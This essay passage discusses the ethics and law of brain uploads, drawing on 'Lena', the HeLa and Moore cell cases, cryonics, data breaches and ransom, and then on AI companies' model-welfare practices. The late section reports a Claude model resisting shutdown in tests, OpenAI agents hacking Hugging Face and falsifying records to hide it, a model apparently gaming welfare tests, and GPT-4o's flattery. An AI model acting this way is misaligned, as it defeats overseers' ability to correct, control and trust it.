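A right to forbid copying doesn't prevent it if the holder has no interest in enforcing that right. The title "Lena" refers to a photograph of the Swedish model Lena Söderberg in a 1972 issue of *Playboy*. Engineers at the University of Southern California scanned part of it to test image-processing software, and researchers copied the file for decades because it was already widely used. According to Communications of the ACM's *In Memory of Lenna*, *Playboy*, which held the copyright, once tried to prohibit this. It soon gave up because it had little to gain from suing engineers. Söderberg later said she wanted the picture retired, but she didn't own the copyright.

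Journals have had more effect. IEEE, Elsevier and Springer now have rules against the picture in at least some of their publications, and researchers need to publish. A ban like this only works on people who want something from whoever imposes it, so a company running Acevedo's upload in private could ignore one.

### Henrietta Lacks

Witte (2026), in *The immortal life of Henrietta Lacks lawsuits gets a bit shorter*, describes how doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a poor tobacco farmer with five children, without her knowledge in 1951. Taking such samples without permission was legal at the time. Lacks died that year, aged 31. Other human cells had soon died in the laboratory, but hers became HeLa, the first human cell line that scientists could grow indefinitely. HeLa cells contributed to the polio vaccine, genetic mapping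 and COVID-19 vaccines.

The economics of HeLa cells resemble those of Acevedo's file. The cells double about once a day, so a single cell with enough food and room could have a billion descendants in a month. A laboratory that has one vial can grow more, which is why a vial costs only a few hundred dollars. Johns Hopkins says it never sold the cells or profited from them. Commercial suppliers did sell them, and other companies made money by using them. According to Jenna Greene's Reuters column *Novartis règle discrètement le litige concernant Henrietta Lacks*, the Lacks estate says the drug company Novartis holds hundreds of patents on things it developed using HeLa. The family received nothing for seventy years, during which some of them were chronically ill and had no health insurance.

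In 2021 the estate sued Thermo Fisher, a biotechnology company that sold HeLa products. Chemistry World reports that the estate asked for all the net profit and for an order banning the company from using the cells without its permission. The two sides settled in 2023. Novartis settled in February 2026 after asking for extensions for eighteen months. Both agreements are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether the family won any control over the cells or only money. When Novartis settled, suits against the drug companies Ultragenyx and Viatris were still going.

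Ultragenyx uses HeLa cells to produce the viruses that carry its gene therapies. The company says it has never made a profit from the cells. In 2024 Judge Deborah Boardman refused to dismiss the Lacks estate's suit against it. Pharmaphorum's *Judge says Ultragenyx must face Henrietta Lacks estate suit* quotes her describing the ruling as "one modest conclusion", that the company might plausibly owe the estate something if the estate's allegations are true. In March 2025 she also refused to give the company an early judgment, in *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc*.

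Maryland allows three years to bring a claim like the estate's, and Ultragenyx argues that the estate sued too late because the family has known the facts for decades. But under a Maryland law from the 1930s, a company that does business in the state without registering can't use that defence, and the estate says Ultragenyx never registered. The Lawyers' Committee (2023), a civil rights group, argued in a supporting brief that the company causes a new injury every time it uses the cells without consent. That argument is about who gets paid when applied to cells, but it would be literally true of an upload because each new copy is somebody else who can be hurt.

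The family has had more success controlling the HeLa genome data than the cells. In 2013 scientists in Germany published the genome without asking the family, and took it offline when relatives objected. That August the US National Institutes of Health agreed that researchers would have to apply for access to the data, and gave family members seats on the committee that reviews the applications. The agreement came before the data had spread as widely as the cells, and the agency had influence because it pays for so much American research.

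### Moore's spleen

American judges have already considered whether people own cells that doctors have removed from them. In 1976, surgeons at the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. Over the next seven years his doctor, David Golde, had him travel from Seattle to give blood and other samples. Golde was using Moore's cells to develop a cell line, which the university patented. According to Moore's complaint, a company promised Golde and the university at least $330,000 for access to the research.

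In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the state's supreme court held that Moore could sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests, but couldn't sue anyone for taking his property. The majority doubted that he still owned the cells once they had left his body, and considered the patented cell line distinct from them. It also worried that if Moore owned the cells, any laboratory that received some could be liable, even if it had no way of knowing that Golde had deceived him. Justice Stanley Mosk objected in dissent that a non-disclosure claim would let a patient sue the doctor but not the companies that profit.

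Acevedo would be even worse off under this rule. He agreed to the scan, and nothing in the story suggests that the researchers hid their plans from him, so he might not have a claim against anyone. The Lacks estate has got further than Moore did against a later user, but in another state and under a different legal theory, unjust enrichment, in which a court considers whether it is fair for a company to keep a benefit.

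The *Moore* majority's concern for innocent laboratories is reasonable for cells, because a scientist can't tell from a vial where its contents came from. The concern is much weaker for uploads, because a host that starts Acevedo's upload can ask it what it agreed to. Stripped-down copies would be an exception, since some of the compressed versions in the story lack most or all of his memories.

### Cells do not suffer

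Laboratories wronged Lacks and her family, but they did not hurt the cells. Producing more vials of HeLa did not add to the harm and may have helped save lives, so there is a good case for letting scientists keep the cells and making companies pay the family. But if an upload is miserable, every copy adds as much harm as the first, and paying its relatives does not help it.

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between laws that forbid anyone to take something without the holder's consent and laws that let people take it if they pay compensation. Unjust enrichment works in the second way, and what a company owes depends on what it gained. Ultragenyx's defence shows how badly this would suit uploads. Somebody who torments a copy for fun makes no money, so a court that only made people hand over their profits would take nothing from him. An upload needs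 the first kind of protection, which would forbid others to use it without its consent.

### Who should be able to say no

The laboratory that makes the scan is a poor choice to hold the right, for the same reason *Playboy* was. It might enforce the right when doing so was profitable, but it would have no particular reason to care what happened to the copies.

The source person is a better choice, and is the only one who can object before the first copy exists. But the right to approve each new copy, which Acevedo had at first, is not enough. The right must also bind people who got the file from someone else. Since copies can run for centuries, it must outlast the source person, so somebody has to inherit it. Heirs may love the person who was scanned but may also need money, and an heir who receives a share of the earnings gains from every extra copy.

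Source people can also be careless with their own copies. In the story, laboratories start to turn away from Acevedo's scan in the mid-2040s, a few years before the court rulings, partly because other people have licensed theirs on easier terms. His refusals protected his own uploads, but the work went to uploads of someone less careful. Calabresi and Melamed also discuss rights that the law doesn't let anyone sell, such as the right not to be a slave. Unless the law also bans the sale of part of the right to forbid copying, one indebted source person with a useful skill could supply an entire industry.

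The upload's own right to stop is probably the one right that nobody should be able to sell. The upload has to live through the work, and it may disagree with a source person who signed a contract years earlier. The right would be of little use to an upload that thinks it is 2033 and that its original is busy down the corridor, so it would have to include being told the truth about the date, the job and the number of other copies. When the researchers in "Lena" first run Acevedo's upload, a fault in the simulation causes it extreme discomfort. It asks them to shut it down, and after seven minutes they do.

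## Clients who pay for their own uploads

In "Lena", nobody pays for Acevedo's comfort, but Gerda's brother pays her host $800 a month for the garden where he visits her, and $300 of that is profit. A host that depends on fees like his has a selfish reason to keep its uploads happy. If it mistreated them, clients could take their money to a rival, sue, and warn everyone they know.

Nobody seems to have set this argument out in full, and the most detailed version is fiction. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015), an upload in 2040 invites anyone to download and run him on certain terms. They must not torture him. They must give him a reasonable chance to pay off what he owes for his computer time, let him talk freely to at least one outside body, such as the government of Canada, and ask before editing him or rolling him back.

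He argues that they would gain by agreeing. The hope of a share of what he earns gives him a reason to do his best, but if he can only hope to avoid punishment, he will do as little as he can get away with. Users who cut him off from the outside give him no reason to cooperate. Anyone who runs him secretly will eventually have to delete him to keep the secret, and might face charges of kidnapping or murder.

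LoadBear pays his way by working, but the argument is stronger when a client pays, because the host then earns its money without needing any work from the upload. The host also has a reputation to protect. Gerda's brother pays $300 a month, much less than the $2,500 the host could make by renting a copy of her to the man with the grudge. But suppose the host has 10,000 clients like her brother, and a tenth of them would leave if they read about the rental in the news. Renting Gerda out for a year would bring in $30,000, while losing those clients for a year would cost $3.6 million. The host would have to be more than 99% sure of keeping the rental secret to expect a profit from it.

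Secret work is a bigger temptation. If the host ran one hidden copy of each client's upload and each copy made $1,500 a month, it would take in $15 million a month, against $3 million from fees, and would come out ahead even if every client left. If wages fall as far as Hanson expects and each copy's surplus is only $5 a month, the same copies would make $50,000, too little to justify risking a scandal. But the host could also run a hundred copies of each upload and make $5 million. It collects only one fee per client but can keep adding hidden copies as long as somebody will buy their work.

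So the argument holds only if the client cares about the copy, can see how it is doing, and can take it elsewhere. The client must also stay solvent and be around for as long as the danger lasts, and there must be no other copy for somebody else to abuse.

### The first volunteers

Hanson's version of this argument begins before the scan. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that the first scans would destroy the brain. People who agreed to give up their bodies for good would presumably regard uploads as human and expect decent treatment. Without such volunteers, the scanners would have to kill people against their will. *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, adds that the first volunteers would have high incomes and be at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Such people could hold out for good terms.

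Volunteers lose their bargaining power once they are scanned, though, because the scanners then have the file and no longer need the volunteers' agreement. Hanson also expects the scanners to move on soon to the most promising young children, who can't volunteer in any ordinary sense.

The first people scanned may not be successful professionals. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson suggested that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains. These patients are frozen just after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Present scanning methods make Hanson's suggestion more likely, since they start with a brain preserved after death. Cryonics patients chose to be preserved, but they can't read or refuse a scanning firm's terms.

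The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a reason to expect few healthy volunteers. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that even someone who is 80% confident that computers can think should refuse to upload, because uploading would kill them if computers can't be conscious, and a 20% risk of death is large. Uploading could make them more intelligent and extend their life, but Agar expects medicine to offer very long, healthy lives before uploading works, so healthy volunteers would be risking a lot for a fairly small additional benefit.

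He admits he could be wrong about the order. If uploading came first, it could be rational for people with terminal cancer. That would supply volunteers, but a dying person with no other hope has little leverage to negotiate what a company may do with the file in fifty years.

Copying also means that the least demanding volunteer matters most, since copies of one person can fill every vacancy. Hanson wrote in 1994 that investors would seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". He also concedes that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery won't change, and if they did, copies of one enslaved upload could fill every slave job. The volunteer argument is a good reason to think the first uploads would start out free, but a much weaker reason to think later copies would be free.

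### Caring about the copy

Agar's doubts apply here too. A client might pay to be scanned while suspecting that the upload will feel nothing, and would then have little reason to spend much on its happiness.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the upload would be the client. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that people could survive as uploads only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than one particular thing, like a printed book. A person could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies. Goldwater notes that this view conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity. A client who accepted it might feel safe as long as one copy was doing well, while a client who rejected it would think of the upload as somebody else. Neither client would have the same reason to protect every copy that people have to protect their own bodies.

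This is less of a problem than it seems, because people look after others without believing they are the same person. Gerda's brother doesn't need a theory of identity to want her to be happy. Customers can even grow attached to software that was never human, as users of OpenAI's GPT-4o showed when they protested against its withdrawal in 2025.

An upload that pays its own bills would be the most reliable client, since it would itself suffer any mistreatment. But it would need the legal right to own money, and a host that let it send messages and spend. A host that meant to mistreat it would first block its messages and its spending.

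### What her brother can see

Gerda's brother visits on Sundays and she tells him about her week, so she could tell him if she were miserable. Most people with a parent in a nursing home have a worse arrangement, because a parent with dementia may not be able to say what happened.

But he can only ask the Gerda he meets. Even if she is honest, she can't warn him about a second copy at the claims desk because she doesn't know about it.

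The host could also rehearse the visit. The chapter summaries on Hanson's website for *The Age of Em* describe uploads who agree to enter simulations that they can't tell from reality. A dishonest host could put Gerda in one without her consent. It could send her a fake brother on Saturday, listen to what she told him, and restore her from a backup if she complained. On Sunday the real brother would meet a Gerda whom the host had already checked. Hanson expects uploads to be able to verify whom they are talking to, but he is describing a society in which uploads have some say over their own computers.

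LoadBear's demand for uncensored contact with outsiders would help against this, and so would better hardware. Some chips can already sign a statement identifying the program they are running, so a client could check from home that the garden was running as agreed. But the statement covers only one computer, so the client still couldn't tell whether other copies were running elsewhere.

### Moving to a rival

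If the brother became suspicious, he could move Gerda to another host. This works well for a relative in a nursing home, because the old home can't do anything more to her once she has left. But moving an upload means copying the file, and the old host may keep its own copy. Without the $300 a month, it has lost its best reason to treat that copy well. The threat of leaving might protect Gerda, but carrying it out could put the copy left behind in more danger.

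One answer is to never give the host a usable file. Cryptographers know how to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. If the brother kept the key, a host could run Gerda without being able to read her thoughts, talk to her or put her to work, and the copy it kept after he left would be useless. But present methods slow computation by a factor of thousands or more, and even a thousandfold increase would raise Gerda's running cost from $500 a month to $500,000. If the slowdown fell to about 50%, encryption would probably protect uploads better than any contract.

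Hanson suggested early on that uploads avoid hosts. He imagined cautious uploads who live in physical bodies, with "skulls" rigged to self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and who are wary of travelling as data without strong cryptography. That would make them hard to steal. But a backup kept anywhere else is another file to steal, so an upload that wanted to be really safe from theft would have to go without backups and risk dying in an accident.

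### Chatsworth and Alcor

Cryonics firms already do something like a host's job. They look after clients for an indefinite time, and the clients can't complain.

In the 1970s Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, kept frozen bodies in a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. The bodies needed regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen. Some relatives stopped paying, Nelson ran short of money, and the bodies thawed. He didn't tell all the families. The failure became public only in 1979, after nine bodies had decomposed. Several relatives sued, and in 1981 a jury found against him.

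James Bedford, whom Nelson's group froze in 1967, never went into the vault. His family took charge of him and moved him from place to place over the years, and he is still frozen at Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona. His case went as the client-protection argument predicts. There was only one Bedford to protect, and he had relatives who cared, could see whether he was still frozen, and could take him away.

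Alcor tries to make its clients less dependent on their families by taking payment in advance, usually through life insurance. The philosopher Daniel Story (2024) puts the price of preservation at $80,000 or more in *Cryonics*. Part of the money goes into a separate trust, set up in 1997, which invests it and pays for storage, so storage continues even if a client's children lose interest.

A trust could pay for an upload in the same way. Gerda's brother spends $9,600 a year, so at a return of 3% after inflation he would need $320,000 to keep her in the garden forever. If she ran at a thousandth of human speed, which costs 50 cents a month, he would need only $200.

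Slowing Gerda down is risky because the outside world carries on at its usual speed. She would experience about five weeks in a century. If there is a 1% chance each year that her file falls into the wrong hands, the chance over that century is about 63%. Hanson similarly says that instability in the society around them would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live.

A trust also can't care about the upload it pays for. Anders Sandberg, who has a cryonics contract himself, writes on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that he expects frozen people to have almost no voice and to rank below living people with urgent needs. He adds that delay doesn't hurt them, and that they stand a much better chance if somebody remembers and cares about them. A paused upload can also wait, but Gerda is running, so somebody has to keep asking her how she is. A trustee who only checks that the bills are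 correct wouldn't notice if she stopped enjoying the garden.

### When the host goes bankrupt

The Chatsworth bodies were worthless to everyone except the relatives, so they rotted when the money ran out. If Gerda's host failed, its uploads would be its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want to sell them.

The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a sale like this in 2025. About 15 million people had used its service, and its privacy policy allowed it to sell their data if it went bankrupt. It filed for bankruptcy in March. In May the drug company Regeneron won an auction for most of the business, including the data, with a bid of $256 million. More than two dozen states then sued, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's consent. In a further round of bidding, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, offered $305 million, and a judge approved that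 sale in June. The nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

That was a fairly good result for the customers, but they had little to do with it. About 1.9 million had asked the company to delete their data by early June. The rest mostly did nothing, but because state officials intervened and a founder wanted her company back, they got a buyer who promised to respect their privacy.

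Gerda couldn't count on either. Her source person is dead and can't ask for deletion. 23andMe's sale price came to about $20 per customer, while one copy of Gerda at the claims desk makes $18,000 a year, so a buyer who planned to put the uploads to work could outbid one who planned to keep them in their gardens. Her brother's contract might not help much, because American bankruptcy law generally lets a company drop contracts it no longer wants to perform, which would leave him with a claim for money. She would need a law that stops creditors from treating her as an asset.

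### The client who may not die

Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics in 1964, thought clients had nothing to lose. If they didn't like the future, he wrote, they could kill themselves or go back into the freezer. Story disagrees, and one of his counterexamples is a client who is trapped because she is profitable.

In it, a company uploads a cryonics client to a virtual world that runs at 10,000 times normal speed. She finds life there unbearably tedious and wants to end it, but the company won't let its profitable residents die. It runs the world for fifty years, which for her is 500,000 years. An earlier version, Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, used 1,000 times normal speed and a total of 50,000 years. Story calls her predicament a Trap Situation, in which someone's life has permanently stopped being worth living and they can't end it. He claims only that a client can't rule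 it out, not that it is likely. He also points out that a company might forbid suicide because that is best for most residents, and so trap the few for whom it isn't.

The enormous timespans are probably unrealistic unless computing becomes far cheaper. Running Gerda costs $6,000 for each year she experiences, whatever speed she runs at, so 500,000 years would cost $3 billion. No company would spend that on a bored resident unless she somehow brought in more. But fifty years at ordinary speed would cost only $300,000, and wanting to die for that long would still be a serious harm.

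A host can easily profit from a miserable resident if her fee arrives automatically. Suppose Gerda's brother dies and leaves her the $320,000 trust, which pays the host $800 a month for as long as she is running. The trust protects her from another Chatsworth, but it would also pay to keep her in a place she hates. The host makes $300 a month from her whether or not she is happy, and loses that income if she dies.

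Clients could insist on a right to die before agreeing to be scanned, and Hanson expects that uploads will usually have one. The right would have to cover backups as well as the running copy. Otherwise the host could restore Gerda from a backup made in her second year, when she still liked the garden, and start collecting the fee again. She would not remember asking to die, and might take another twenty years to ask again. The right would also have to bind any later owner of the company, since she would be most likely to need it after a sale.

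### Stolen copies and ransom

So far the brother's love has protected Gerda, even if only a little. To a thief it is a way to make money.

Suppose someone steals a client's file for ransom, not out of a grudge or to make insurance claims. The thief sends her brother a recording of her upload in pain and asks for $20,000. Running the upload for a week costs about $115. The thief can use the copy only because someone cares about her, and it becomes more valuable to the thief the more her brother loves her.

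A careful client can still have a copy stolen because of other people's mistakes. In 2023 hackers got into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe whose owners had reused old passwords. Because the service connects relatives, the hackers could then collect information on 6.9 million people, most of whom had done nothing careless.

Paying wouldn't get Gerda back the way it gets a kidnapped child back, because the thief can return one copy and keep another. Companies that pay for stolen data have the same problem. In December 2024 hackers stole the records of millions of pupils and teachers from PowerSchool, an American education software company. The company paid them, and they sent a video that seemed to show them deleting the data. The following May somebody used the same data to extort individual school districts.

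This should make the brother unwilling to pay a large sum at once. A clever thief would instead ask for $500 a week and let him talk to Gerda every Sunday, so he could hear that she was all right. The brother would still have to take the thief's word that there were no other copies of her.

A thief who only wants money may not need to hurt Gerda. A fake recording costs less than running an upload, so if her brother can't tell the difference, the thief might as well bluff and take his money that way. Unfortunately, it is sensible for her brother to demand proof, such as a live conversation about a holiday they took as children. The better the proof he demands, the more likely the thief will have to run the real Gerda to supply it.

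The usual reply to extortion is to refuse in advance. If thieves know that nobody will pay, they can't gain anything by making threats. In symbols, stealing uploads for ransom pays when

$$q \times r > k$$

where $q$ is the share of clients who pay, $r$ is the ransom, and $k$ is what it costs to steal an upload and run it long enough to make the threat. If $r$ is $20,000 and $k$ is $2,000, thieves make a profit as long as more than one client in ten pays. So refusal works only if nearly everybody does it. If a fifth of clients give in, thieves will go on stealing uploads, and because they can't tell in advance who will pay, they will steal those of the other four-fifths too.

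The promise is also hard to keep. The brother might sincerely say he would never pay, then give in when he hears Gerda begging. It could help to put his savings in a trust that may pay a host but never a ransom. Italy tried something similar in 1991 with a law that freezes the assets of a kidnap victim's family. Kidnappings for ransom became much rarer, though the police were also getting better at catching the gangs. Critics complained that the law encouraged families to pay in secret.

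Hanson expects the theft of minds to inspire great moral outrage and charity. If charities spent their money on tracing stolen copies, thieves would suffer. But if they bought copies back, thieves would be paid even when the uploads' own families had refused to pay. Critics made a similar complaint in the 1990s about charities that bought slaves' freedom in Sudan, saying that the money encouraged more raids.

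A thief with many stolen uploads might also carry out the threat after a refusal, as a warning to others. Suppose the thief holds 1,000 uploads and asks $20,000 for each. If news of one upload's torment led ten more clients to pay, the thief would collect $200,000, enough to run that upload for over thirty years. The first families to refuse would therefore be taking a risk on behalf of everyone who came later, and their uploaded relatives would suffer if it went badly.

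And refusing does nothing to stop the man with the grudge, who never wanted the brother's money.

If Gerda is her own client, the thief can send her the demand and threaten to hurt the other Gerda. She would know exactly how the stolen copy felt about pain and which threats would frighten it most. But if she had decided long before the theft never to pay, the copy would remember making that decision too.

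## Commercial AI models: how companies have treated possible minds so far

Companies already rent out copies of software that might conceivably have a mind, though nobody has built an uploaded mind like Gerda. People disagree about whether current AI systems feel anything, but these systems are the only software whose makers have had to weigh a possible mind's welfare against revenue.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bradley and Saad believe it was the first major AI developer to hire an AI welfare officer. It announced its welfare research in April 2025, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current AI development might produce digital minds.

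In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document that it uses in training. In it, the company calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and promises to give Claude's interests appropriate weight. It admits that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. It also notes that the cost of treating a being well can influence people's judgment of its moral status, as the experiments on meat-eaters suggest. In a passage quoted in *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, the company apologises to Claude for any burdens it is needlessly imposing, and mentions competition and limited time and resources among its reasons for falling short.

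Apologies are cheap, so the company's actions, and what it paid for them, are better evidence.

### Ending a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a chat with an abusive user. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that in tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. Claude may end a chat only if the user asks it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user. Anthropic tells it not to end the chat if somebody might be in imminent danger.

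This feature costs Anthropic almost nothing, because very few users will encounter it. Those who do can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so it delays a determined abuser by only a few seconds.

The ability to end chats might even be bad for Claude. In Lawfare, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) warn that ending a chat "could be akin to unintended suicide". If the mind exists only in that one conversation, and not in the model that runs millions of them, Claude can escape an unpleasant user only by ending itself. An upload could leave a customer and continue to exist.

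The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* reports that the company went further on 8 October 2026, announcing a ban on cruelty to its models. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* quotes the announcement at length. The ban covers only sustained cruelty with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing. The main means of enforcement is still for Claude to end the chat, which it can now also do in the programming tool Claude Code.

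Anthropic's ban on persistent, pointless cruelty took effect on 12 November. Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* reports that the company can also suspend accounts that break its rules. It cites an analysis of messages from a panel of American users, a third of whom had sworn at or insulted a chatbot at least once within a year. Banning all rudeness would therefore have threatened many paying customers, while the actual ban affects a few people whom Anthropic is probably glad to lose.

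The exemption for testing may matter more than the ban, because rules for customers don't cover what the company itself does during training and testing. Much of what Bradley and Saad object to in Emma's treatment, such as deceiving her and erasing her memory, happens during those stages.

### Keeping old models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model again. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company releases for at least as long as the company exists. Like storing a paused upload, this is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters would fill about two terabytes, which would cost roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

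Offering an old model to the public is much more expensive because it ties up hardware. The company says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A commenter in the discussion *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* asks how OpenAI then manages to offer about a hundred models.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about retiring. It did ask for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who would miss a particular model, and Anthropic provided both.

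Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still talk to it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The model had asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so the company gave it a blog, and staff review the essays without editing them. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users love it, and hasn't promised the same to other models. It thinks models' preferences are worth acting on "at least when the cost of doing so is low".

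Treating models kindly when they are retired may also benefit the company. When Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in fictional tests and had no acceptable way to object, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retirement gives them less to worry about. Alongside this risk, it lists the loss to users, the loss to researchers and the models' welfare, which it calls the most speculative of the four concerns. None of its measures so far has meant giving up much work that customers would have paid for, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do for a mind when doing so is expensive.

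The columnist Parmy Olson argues in *Anthropic has bigger problems than Claude's feelings* that Anthropic's concern for its chatbot distracts the company from cybersecurity and from setting proper limits on AI.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how five AI models treat other models, such as ones working under their direction. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most considerate overall and the most likely to support a subordinate that expressed distress, but it was more considerate when helping required it to give up less. The researchers can't tell whether concern for the other model's welfare caused any of this behavior. The pattern could still matter because another AI may well control a future digital mind.

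### What GPT-4o's users were defending

OpenAI once brought a model back because its customers demanded it. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were fond of GPT-4o's warm manner, and some considered it a friend or a partner. They protested, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers. Free users didn't get it back. In January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired it on 13 February.

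This looks like an example of the client-protection argument, since customers cared about a model and the company gave way to keep them. But the customers won access to GPT-4o, which they could demand without knowing whether it was miserable in its work. If it had been, their protest would have made it do more of that work.

Some users did talk about the model's own interests, and seem to have cared about more than themselves. But a campaign for the model's sake would presumably have asked for things like a way for it to refuse abusive users. Some campaigners wanted OpenAI to publish the weights, which would have secured their access permanently but also let anyone do anything to any copy, as happens to Acevedo in "Lena".

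The retirement also complicates the question of whether Gerda is profitable to host. A tenth of a percent of ChatGPT's users was still several hundred thousand people, and their subscriptions may well have covered the cost of running the model. But OpenAI could use the same chips for newer models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* likewise says the company retires old models to make room for new ones. When computers are scarce, the real cost of keeping a mind running is what the computer could otherwise earn. Gerda's brother pays $800 a month, which is plenty if her host can always buy another machine. If it can't, and a new upload would bring in $2,000 a month on hers, the host will want to remove her.

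OpenAI had other reasons to drop GPT-4o. It tended to flatter people, and families were suing the company over the model's conversations with relatives who had killed themselves. Users' attachment to a model can therefore give a company reason to retire it as well as to keep it.

### Suleyman's case against model welfare

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, thinks companies should not build AI that seems conscious. He published an essay on the subject in the same month as the GPT-4o protests. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's CEO of artificial intelligence believes advocating for 'rights, model welfare* quotes his main worry, that people will believe in the illusion so strongly that they campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship.

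Suleyman (2026) made his fullest statement in September, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, where he accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning. The company trains Claude on a text suggesting that it might be a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count in their own right. Claude then expresses uncertainty about its own status, and people take this as a sign that it might be a moral patient. He also objects that a model trained to act like an ethical person will inevitably seem to have a self that needs protecting. And he thinks consciousness probably arises only in living things, which, unlike language models, have to keep themselves alive and stable.

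Some people who worry about model welfare doubt that a model's answers about its own welfare are reliable evidence. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them. In *Claude Opus 5*, he reviews a later model that did very well on the same kind of test, and he suspects it was mainly better at taking the test. Bradley and Saad give a reason to expect this. A company that sells a digital mind has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is easier than preventing suffering.

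But training can just as easily produce a denial. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, Microsoft's draft code, also from September 2026, declares its AI "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. Suleyman says the company will use the code to train its models, so if one of them later denies feeling anything, that won't be evidence of whether it does either.

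The circle would be easier to avoid with uploads, because the way an upload talks about its feelings would come from a human brain that no company had trained. Suleyman's biological objection would still apply, since an upload isn't alive in his sense.

He also fears that an AI which believes it has rights will be harder to control. He points to the OpenAI agents that hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and falsified records to hide the hack, and asks us to imagine them also believing that their makers had wrongly imprisoned them. Anthropic is betting instead that a model with some recourse has less reason to rebel. The Hugging Face case shows that agents can escape and deceive without any grievance about their rights, but it doesn't show whether a grievance would make them behave worse or whether better treatment would help.

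In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman explains why AI should never get rights*, Suleyman says that AI models lack a pain network, so they can't suffer and switching them off makes no difference. He also says that people's emotional connection with AI companions is "still super important". On this view, Microsoft could profit from that attachment and owe the companion nothing. That is a reason to want better evidence than a company's own statement, though not a reason to think he's wrong.

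### What experts expected

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Just over half worked on digital minds or on AI research and policy, and most of the rest were forecasters, philosophers or other academics. Many came from networks already interested in the subject, so the sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible at 90%, and the chance that somebody will have made one by 2050 at 50%. The median participant also expected that, ten years after the first digital mind is made, companies would be the main producers of about 65% of them.

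The survey also asked whether the lives of all these minds, taken together, would be good or bad ten years after the first one. Participants had to assume that the first was an AI system built with machine learning by 2040. The 52 who answered gave a median rating of 5 and a mean of 4.4, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. A fifth expected the total to be negative.

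The optimists thought developers might design minds to be happy, or that rewarding success during training might make them enjoy succeeding. They also argued that happier minds might be more productive, more stable or easier to sell. The pessimists expected companies to neglect welfare and aim for usefulness and obedience. Some thought training itself might be painful, or that users would treat the minds as tools.

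Optimists and pessimists both expect companies to pursue profit, but optimists place the happiest point on McInerney's curve closer to the most productive one. Bradley and Saad lean towards pessimism, at least about companies giving AI systems extra pleasure to make up for harm, because most shoppers choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that had good lives. The idea that happiness sells is especially weak, because a cheerful manner should sell equally well if the mind behind it is bored or in pain.

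The average can also be positive when many minds are suffering. If ten billion digital minds had mildly pleasant lives and one billion were wretched, the average might still be slightly positive.

### Working gladly for nothing

Bradley and Saad argue that a company might wrong an AI even if the AI enjoyed its work. In their thought experiment, an AI named Emma files taxes without pay, so the engineers have good reason to make her selfless and extremely hard-working. If asked, she would say how happy she was to do this work. Bradley and Saad think the company still exploits her. A human doing her job would normally have a right to wages and to a free choice. Emma is completely under the company's control, and it shaped her attitudes by deceiving her, monitoring her thoughts and frightening her out of the ones it didn't want.

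Paying her would be better than not, but they doubt it would be enough. She can't look for another job or easily get at the money, and an owner who pays slaves something can still exploit them. Her consent is also suspect, because the company would need it before starting the process that turns her into somebody who consents, and the company has to deceive her for much of that process.

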